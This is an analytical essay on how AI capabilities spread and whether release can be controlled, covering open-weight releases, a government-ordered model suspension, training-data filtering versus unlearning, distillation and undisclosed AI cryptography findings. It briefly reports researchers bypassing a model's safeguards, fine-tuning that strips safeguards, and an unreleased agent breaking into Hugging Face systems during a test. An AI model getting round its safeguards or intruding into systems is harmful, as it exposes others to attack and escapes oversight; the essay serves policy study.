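In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download from one another rather than from a central website. Meta asked websites to remove copies, and some did, but the torrent kept circulating. Within days a programmer had published software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Meta knew whom it had approved, but a single leak left it unable to recall the weights. That July it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

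OpenAI was more cautious with gpt-oss. In July 2025 it postponed the release to run more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. The company trained copies of the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous other people could make it. It reported that these copies stayed below the level it classed as high risk, and released the model in August. OpenAI had to judge from these tests what users might do with the model years later, perhaps with better methods than it had.

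In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone abroad could already download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so each release of a more powerful open model would shrink what the rule could control. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

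### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months later the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw a closed model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity work.

On the afternoon of 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor problem.

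The problem was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify weaknesses in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

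The episode shows that a government can get a company under its jurisdiction to switch off a closed model within hours, and can allow the model back within three weeks. It is weaker evidence that the government used this power well. The order gave no specific reasons, and most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger.

Users keep a model's output even after a successful recall. If Fable 5 had found a serious weakness in somebody's software on 10 June, the user would still have known about it on 13 June. Other developers can also train their own models on a model's answers, a technique called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. If he is right, Anthropic can no longer recall all of Fable 5's abilities, because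 some are now in Kimi K3, which nobody can withdraw.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Until it released them, it could still have changed its mind. Within days, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Releasing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own machines.

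Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3's hacking abilities during the interval and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a simulated attack on a company's network, and it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. The most capable American models averaged 28.5, and GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at such work, averaged 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

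The two bodies had shown that the release would give anyone access to better hacking tools, though not the best ones, but they had no power to prevent it. American regulators cannot directly control what a Chinese laboratory releases (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Moonshot could have cancelled the release, and the Chinese government could presumably have ordered it to.

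Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as promised. That day, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that seven companies were already offering K3 to customers. From then on, a government could restrict the use of K3 but could not recall it. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* makes this point against proposals for an American ban, and suggests narrower measures. The Commerce Department could forbid American companies to host Chinese models, under the powers it used in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Government buyers could also require models to pass security tests. Another article in Just Security proposes requiring developers to pass safety tests before selling any model, Chinese or American.

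These measures would mainly affect companies that obey the law. They could be worthwhile for that reason, because the American government worries, among other things, that businesses will build Chinese models with hidden faults into important systems. But a company can run K3 on computers with no internet connection, where regulators would struggle to detect it, and can alter the model until its origin is hard to establish, as Tom's Hardware explains. Criminals abroad could ignore an American ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had imposed no general ban on these models by mid-October. A rule that took effect in November limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. It may delay Moonshot's next model but does not affect copies of K3.

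### What still limits a released model

Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, because many people would not know where else to look. It does much less to stop someone determined, who only needs to find one person with a copy.

Licences restrain businesses more than they restrain criminals. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to AI models and has total revenue above $20 million over twelve months to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A large cloud provider would probably comply, because Moonshot could sue it and its customers would ask about the licence, but an anonymous user has little reason to.

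Very large models also need expensive computers. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in its memory, but they fit on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which has about 2.3 terabytes. In late November those chips cost $7.19 an hour each to rent, according to an index quoted by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), so the server would cost about $58 an hour. Most people could not afford to run K3 around the clock, but a small company or a criminal gang could. Companies that rent out chips could turn away suspicious customers if they knew what those customers were doing. Small open-weight models run on a laptop, so they avoid this limit.

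Time may reduce the danger from some released models. A model that can find weaknesses in today's software becomes less useful to attackers as programmers fix those weaknesses. Time helps much less against biological threats, because people cannot replace their immune systems the way they replace old software.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Since a developer cannot correct a model after releasing its weights, it might try to remove dangerous knowledge beforehand. One approach, called unlearning, trains a finished model further so that it stops giving certain information. So far the results have not lasted. A 2023 study suggested why: further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves the abilities themselves in place. More training can then remove the wrapper. Researchers have repeatedly undone such safeguards with a few hundred training steps or fewer, each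 a small adjustment of the weights.

The alternative is never to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on the same text with material relevant to biological weapons filtered out.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter first searched every document for words on a list of technical terms. Over 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms, so they passed without further checks. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded all the rest. In another version, they ran a small AI classifier on the rest during the final stage of training and kept the documents it classified as harmless, which roughly halved the number discarded at that stage. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing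 needed for training.

They then tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons but not themselves dangerous. Models can do well on such tests without knowing the subject. On the original set, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

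In the more important test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on the kind of material that had been filtered out. They trained for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking, one of the best of those added safeguards, stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from Wikipedia, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

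This is good evidence that leaving knowledge out works better than covering it up, but the models were small. K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and a larger model might work out more of the missing material from what remained. The attacks also took only about 17 hours on two chips, and someone with more money could train for much longer. The questions tested facts, which are only part of what a person would need to make a weapon.

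Filtering also failed when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models used almost as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, but none of the defences worked when an attacker combined further training with supplied passages. The harm may be limited where the information is easy to find, since a person could find the same passage with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biology, which worked no better than filtering alone and sometimes improved the models' test scores.

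How well filtering works seems to depend heavily on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues cite research that found it ineffective in gpt-oss, the same family of models that scored above the human average on virology troubleshooting. They conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole area of science, and poorly for general behaviour such as a willingness to be rude. It may not work for hacking, because a programmer who repairs a weakness needs much the same knowledge as a criminal who exploits it.

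Filtering knowledge out of a model's training data means that anyone who wants to restore the missing ability needs more time, though the knowledge remains in libraries and in scientists' heads. The developer has to filter before release, because it cannot remove knowledge from copies that other people already hold.

### The case for open weights

Many people in the industry think that the benefits of releasing weights justify the loss of control. On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot released K3's weights, a group of companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. *Open letters about AI development*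 (Willison, 2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models, which were a reasonable worry after what had happened to Fable 5.

The signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace. They first argue that defenders need AI as capable as the attackers'. An incident that July gives this argument some support. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, which used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its response (*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI*, 2026). One incident cannot show that a closed model would have done worse. But Anthropic admits that its filters on Fable 5 block some routine defensive work, and a company with its own copy of a model does not depend on a developer's filters.

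The signatories also argue that outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults. Casper and colleagues agree that open weights help research, citing DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the leading ones. The letter's comparison with open-source software is less convincing. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, most users install the correction because the flaw endangers them, but a person who wants to misuse an AI model has no reason to install a correction that would prevent it. Researchers also can't read a file of weights the way programmers read code.

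The argument about power is harder to answer. If only a few companies hold advanced AI, they can decide who uses it and on what terms, and governments can make those decisions for them. In the Fable 5 suspension, users around the world lost a product overnight because of one government's order. Customers who fear this want a model that nobody can recall. According to CEPA, nearly 200 start-ups told the American government that they depended on Chinese open-weight models because they could not afford the leading closed ones. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect and keep sensitive data on their own machines.

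Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models, because they sell chips, rent out computers or build products on models that others have paid to train. Anthropic sells closed models. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to look for a test that doesn't depend on trusting either one.

One such test is marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the danger from what people can already obtain. By this standard, releasing a model no more capable than those already available does little harm. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. On a test of writing programs that exploit software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent and K3 scored 32 per cent. A regulator might accept that increase, and then a similar one every few months, until the total increase was far larger than anyone would have approved at the start. The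 regulator could still refuse the next release, but could not take back the earlier ones.

### If somebody steals the weights

A developer can recall a closed model only if nobody has stolen its weights, as the letter's signatories point out. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so stealing one could save a great deal of money. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case up to December 2025, though victims may not notice a theft or may not disclose it.

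A stolen model could be more dangerous than one released on purpose. A developer planning an open release can filter the training data and test what happens when people tamper with the model. The developer of a closed model may rely more on filters that run on its own computers, which would not protect a stolen copy. Much can depend on such safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share the same underlying model but have different safeguards.

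On the other hand, a thief may not want to share. A government that stole a leading model would gain more by keeping it secret, so there might be only a few copies. For a time, somebody might be able to find and destroy them, but the owner would first have to discover the theft and could never be sure of having found every copy. If the thief posted the weights online, as somebody did with LLaMA, it would be too late to destroy them all.

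Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Companies could make some improvements quickly if they worked together, but securing their buildings and hardware supply would probably take years. They also lack governments' secret intelligence about who might be trying to break in.

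## How fast does an AI capability spread once it has been shown to be possible?

A company that keeps its model's weights secure can still lose its lead, because rivals can build a model with the same abilities themselves. They may not know how the company did it, but knowing it can be done is often enough to make them try.

### Why an announcement helps rivals

Proof that an AI capability is possible can make a project worth funding. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that today's methods could produce a certain capability worth $100 million. If they could, a year's work costing $20 million would have a 30 per cent chance of producing it. The overall chance of success is 15 per cent, so the laboratory would spend $20 million to earn an average of $15 million, and it should not start the project. If a competitor then demonstrates the capability, the laboratory's chance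 of success rises to 30 per cent and its average earnings to $30 million. It should now start work, even though it has learned nothing about the method.

These figures are invented, and coming second usually pays less than coming first. In this example, the project would still be worthwhile if second place were worth more than about $67 million.

The laboratory should also persist for longer after the demonstration. Two years of failure should otherwise lower its estimate of the chance that the goal is reachable from 50 per cent to about 33 per cent. Once it knows that the goal is reachable, it can attribute failure to its approach, as the British laser-builders could after January 1970. Even a short demonstration also shows what kind of problem a system can solve and how long it takes, which helps rivals decide where to look.

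### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case in AI is the reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI reported that the finished o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics competition for strong school pupils, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o.

OpenAI said it had done this with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training process rewards success. It also published graphs showing that o1's scores rose steadily with more of this practice and with more time to think about each question. But OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, who saw only a summary, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

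The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with its weights and a paper explaining the method. DeepSeek took one of its existing models and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the right format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. After further training, R1 scored 79.8 per cent, about the same as o1. DeepSeek also described its failed attempts at two other approaches, grading each step of the reasoning and searching through possible steps as a chess program searches through moves. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI was using one or the other, so this probably saved them some effort.

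DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview and 46 days after the full version of o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. But Reuters had reported on a secret OpenAI reasoning project called Q* in November 2023. If Q* was an early form of o1, as many people assume, OpenAI had been working on the idea for at least fourteen months before R1 appeared.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much OpenAI's announcement influenced its work. DeepSeek had published its main training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it may already have been heading in the same direction. The effect of DeepSeek's own paper is clearer. OpenAI's announcement had given other laboratories a goal, but DeepSeek's publication let a few students at Berkeley, including Jiayi Pan, reproduce the central result within days, on a simple number game and for less than $30 worth of computing.

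### How researchers measure the lag

The diffusion lag is the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes available to a wider group. Most measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, which nobody can take back once their weights are released.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between an open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

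The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models overall. In May 2026 it put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points, which is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2026 it estimated that the gap in hacking and related skills was six to seven months.

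| Measured by | What was measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of release | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
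| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |

Some of these figures differ only because they come from different dates. An open-weight model is closest to the leaders on the day it comes out, and the gap then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model replaces it. K3.1 Pro therefore went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month without getting worse. For the same reason, a measurement on release day gives a lower figure than an average over the year.

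Measuring the lag back from an open model's release also understates how long people waited for a particular ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Kimi K3 did not match it in July, but K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November. People who wanted an open model as good as Fable 5 may have waited up to 148 days, more than twice the 64 days that K3.1 Pro was behind at release.

The indexes are uncertain. Between its two reports, Epoch AI revised its score for one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 142.4 to 147.2, a change more than half as large as the gap between open and closed models. The difference between three months and four is therefore weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

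The longer lag in hacking is more likely to be real. K3 did much worse than the best American models in the government testers' simulated attack. A general index can hide a weakness like this, because high scores on school mathematics and short programming tasks can offset a low score on a long attack. Someone worried about a particular danger needs a measurement of that danger, but most dangers have no published measurement.

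### What the laboratories have not released

All these measurements start from a closed model's public release, but its developer has usually had the model for some time by then. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. OpenAI announced results from its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement would add 117 days to the lag of any open model that later matched it, and OpenAI's staff must have seen the results even earlier.

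Whether to count the time a model is kept private depends on the question. A government that wants to know how long a dangerous ability takes to spread to everyone after it first appears should count from the private model, which makes the true lag longer than the published one. Rivals can respond only to what they have heard about, so they start trying to catch up at the announcement or the first believable rumour. A company that keeps a model secret for six months may gain six months, but it doesn't slow rivals once they know.

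### How rivals catch up

Laboratories can learn from one another in several ways, and the easiest is to read what others publish. The leading American companies now publish few details of how they train their best models, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and other makers of open-weight models often release technical reports alongside the weights. One company's report can help all its competitors, including those that publish nothing.

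Staff can take unwritten knowledge with them when they change jobs, much as knowledge of how to build the TEA laser spread through visits and new appointments. California, where many AI laboratories are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid people to work for a competitor. In April 2025, Meta's best released model was about 11 points behind OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index. That summer, Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers, including people who had worked on o1. By April 2026, its Muse Spark was less than 3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The recruits probably helped, but Meta was also spending enormous sums on computers, and it is not known how much each contributed to the improvement.

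Some knowledge is stolen. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computers while he was setting up a business in China. The files he took described how to build and run the machines. That information is valuable, but it would not give anyone a trained model, as stealing the model's weights would.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, gives a rival some of that model's abilities without stealing its files. In DeepSeek's R1 paper, a model with 32 billion weights scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition after being trained directly with reinforcement learning. A model of the same size trained on examples that R1 had helped to produce scored 72.6 per cent on the same test. Soon afterwards, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a strong mathematical reasoner on only 1,000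 worked examples from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

In both cases the student already had a lot of general knowledge, so the examples mostly trained it to use that knowledge. Distillation also requires access to the teacher's answers, and it seldom produces a student better than the teacher. OpenAI made o1 harder to distil by hiding its reasoning, but said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later replied that R1 had not learned its reasoning by copying OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some AI-written text.

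Companies can try to detect distillation, but it looks much like ordinary use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By the time a company closes such accounts, the rival already has the answers. The surest defence is to keep the model private, but then the company earns nothing from it.

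### What happens as costs fall

A capability can also spread without any contact between laboratories, because training a model to a given standard gets cheaper. Programmers find more efficient methods, and chip makers sell more computing power for the same money. A simple model of this is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

where C₀ is what the capability cost when somebody first achieved it, C(t) is what it costs *t* months later, and *h* is the number of months in which the cost halves. Rearranging the formula gives the wait until the cost falls to some lower amount C:

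t = h × log₂(C₀/C)

Suppose that a capability first cost $1 billion and that the halving time *h* is 8 months. Falling to $10 million, a hundredth of the original cost, would take about 6.64 halvings, or about 53 months.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that better methods had halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This estimate excludes the falling price of computing, which had been halving about every two and a half years. With both included, the total cost halved about every 6.3 months (1/8 + 1/30 = 1/6.3), which is probably the best-supported figure.

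| Halving time *h* | $1 billion falls to $100 million | Falls to $10 million | Falls to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months | 140 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months | 80 months |
| 6.3 months | 21 months | 42 months | 63 months |
| 4 months | 13 months | 27 months | 40 months |

Costs may now be falling faster than that. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemma 2 27B, released a year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4, scored slightly higher with a tenth of the training computation. That implies that the computation needed halves in just under four months, and any fall in chip prices would reduce the cost further. But a single pair of models is weak evidence, since anyone looking for a striking comparison will choose the most efficient new model. The formula also covers only the final training, and a laboratory that has to find the method for itself will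 have to pay for staff and failed experiments too.

The formula cannot explain why open-weight models follow so closely. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. If the computation needed to reach a given level halves every 8 months, Moonshot should have needed about 28 months to match GPT-5 with that little computation. It came within 2 points of GPT-5 in under six months. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and companies can train their models to do well on popular tests. Even so, the difference between 28 months and six is large enough to suggest that Moonshot either had better methods or learned much from other companies' models and papers.

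When a company then releases the weights, everyone else can skip the training and pay only to run the model. The formula therefore describes how a capability spreads by the slowest route, when nobody publishes, leaks or distils anything.

### Who gets there first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why cheaper training may not wipe out the advantage of the richest companies. They describe two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the companies with the largest budgets, gets more from the same budget.

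As training becomes more efficient, old capabilities spread to more people, while the best-funded developers go on reaching new ones first. If efficiency doubles, a university with $10 million can do what used to cost $20 million, and a company with $1 billion can do what would have cost $2 billion, which may be something nobody has done before.

The richest developers would lose this advantage if extra computing stopped producing better models, or if an ability had a ceiling, as when a program plays a simple game perfectly. A clever idea can also let a smaller laboratory get ahead for a time. But if Pilz, Heim and Brown are generally right, a dangerous capability will usually appear first in a few large companies, and governments will have some time to prepare before it becomes cheap. They therefore argue that those companies should test for such capabilities and share what they find, as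 two of them did in December 2026.

### Google's secret circuits

The December disclosures concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Much of it relies on problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. The widely used RSA system, for example, relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product. Multiplying them is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to reverse the process. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could solve this problem and the one behind elliptic curve cryptography, another common system. The American standards agency, NIST, has already issued "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

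In March 2026, Google tested how well a company could announce a discovery in this field while hiding the method. Its researchers reported that a quantum computer could break elliptic curve cryptography with fewer resources than anyone had published. They withheld the circuits, which are the step-by-step instructions for the computer, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that one has something without revealing it. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that this let outsiders check the result without showing attackers how to do it.

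The proof had a flaw. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found it could also be used to "prove" false claims, including that a quantum computer could do the job without performing any essential operations. Google corrected the flaw in April.

On 2 June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, published his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). They needed 1,192 logical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, compared with 1,175 for Google's smallest design, but used 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. One of the Google researchers, quoted by Karetnikov (2026) in *PQC*, congratulated him and said that Schrottenloher had read the team's earlier papers and "put two and two together".

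The secret lasted about two months. Google had disclosed how small the circuits were, which part of the calculation they improved, and that the rest followed a standard design, so Schrottenloher knew where to look and how to tell when he had succeeded. He was also a specialist in a field with a large published literature, so two months is probably near the shortest delay that secrecy can achieve.

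### The cryptography findings of December 2026

By autumn 2026, people were openly discussing whether AI would break widely used cryptography. In September, Pimpale (2026) argued in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption rests on uncertain mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. In October, the cryptographer Matthew Green predicted that AI would become far better than people at finding such weaknesses. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more hopeful, because cryptographers tend to build in more protection than they need (Schneier, 2026, *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*).

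In November, rumours spread that AI companies were hiding something, and some people falsely claimed that AI had broken RSA. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie two of NIST's new standards. One paper described a faster way for a quantum computer to attack them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack posed no practical danger because it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. A panel of cryptographers who had seen the results in advance advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards.

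Even the title of that paper was hard to keep secret. Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the title, a kind of fingerprint that he could later use to prove he had known it. A good hash cannot be turned back into the original words, but anyone can check whether a guess produces the same hash. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), Michael DeBono used two AI models to generate plausible titles until one matched. The title named both the mathematical problem and the type of attack. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, did not see why Anthropic had kept waiting to publish after the rumours began, since the result did not yet threaten anyone.

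The more serious findings were separate, and the companies have not published them. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American government bodies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. A few hours later, eight large technology companies backed the advice and urged everyone else to follow it. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company "were briefed on something" but could not give details (TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* (2026)).

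On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models in recent months, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. Both companies also planned to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, starting with the most important systems.

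### What the companies gave away

Anyone who wants to find the same weaknesses now knows that they exist. They also know from the statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, where no software update can remove them. Since the post-quantum standards are unaffected, a searcher can concentrate on older systems. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third laboratory with a similar model has good reason to expect success. The companies may have found different weaknesses, but two separate successes are better evidence than one that today's best AI can make such discoveries.

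These companies had expected to spend years replacing their cryptography, which is expensive and disruptive for a large company. The hurry in their planned migration dates suggests they think somebody else could find the weaknesses fairly soon. They may just be cautious, but they did point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

The companies still disclosed much less than Google had in March. They did not name the affected systems or say how much computing an attack would need. The NSA tells operators in its guidance to remove several older methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but these were never approved for national security systems, and the agency did not say that anyone had broken them. Anyone looking for these weaknesses can draw only weak conclusions from that list and lacks the precise target that Schrottenloher had.

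The models are also unreleased, so rivals cannot distil them. Their remaining routes are theft, a leak, hiring someone who knows the method, or finding the weaknesses independently. Many people may know at least part of the secret, because the companies have briefed officials and at least one other firm. If 200 people knew the method and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of keeping it secret for a year, the chance that all of them would do so is about 82 per cent.

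### What secrecy can buy

Withholding the method gives defenders time to replace weak systems before most attackers know how to exploit them. The companies can also reverse this decision, which they could not do after publishing. Publishing the method would have helped criminals and foreign intelligence services immediately, while most organisations would have needed years to respond.

How much time this gains depends on how quickly others catch up and how long the migration takes. Anthropic and OpenAI need about seven months. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), American and British authorities want organisations to finish upgrading by the start of 2031, which is about 49 months away. The American government has given some of its agencies until 2035. Open-weight models have recently been three to six months behind the public leaders. Even if the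 private models that found the weaknesses were a year ahead of anything public, an open-weight model of similar general ability could exist well before 2031. Training one would by then be about 70 times cheaper if the cost halves every 8 months, or about 220 times cheaper if it halves every 6.3 months.

Someone with such a model might still not find the weaknesses. The companies have not revealed how many attempts their models needed or how much their researchers helped, and general test scores don't reliably show whether a model can do one rare piece of mathematics. But the safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT could not stop people from using an open-weight model to search. The weaknesses could easily become known after the two companies have protected themselves but before most other organisations have finished doing so.

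Secrecy also does not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted. The NSA says that adversaries are storing encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. If one of them finds a usable attack in 2030, it could read messages it recorded in 2026 that were encrypted with a vulnerable system, even if the sender upgraded in 2027, because the sender cannot get the recordings back.

Keeping the evidence secret also means that outsiders must make expensive decisions whose reasons they cannot check. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the post-quantum methods are relatively new and cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in them. Anthropic's lattice papers, published two days before the advice, had made that concern more pressing. The panel that reviewed those papers suggested combining methods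 that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery cannot defeat them all. An organisation can follow the panel's suggestion without knowing what the companies found.

By saying nothing in public, the companies could have avoided giving rivals this proof of possibility, but they could not have explained to millions of organisations why they should hurry without admitting that there was something to fear. Silence also would not have stopped other laboratories from looking. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued that week, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries, and the two companies cited her argument.

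## Can the use of a known technology be held back?

Governments can sometimes stop people from using a technology even after many people know how to make it. Chemists in every industrial country know how to make nerve gas, but very few governments keep any.

### Five attempts at restraint

| Technology | What governments control | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Uranium, plutonium and enrichment equipment | Nine countries have them, up from four in 1963 |
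| Biological weapons | Very little; members mostly rely on promises | The Soviet Union cheated for almost twenty years |
| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles, factories and ingredients | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria used sarin after joining |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Factories and trade | Members have phased out about 99 per cent |
| Human cloning and embryo editing | Clinics, funding and careers | No confirmed clones; three children with edited genes |

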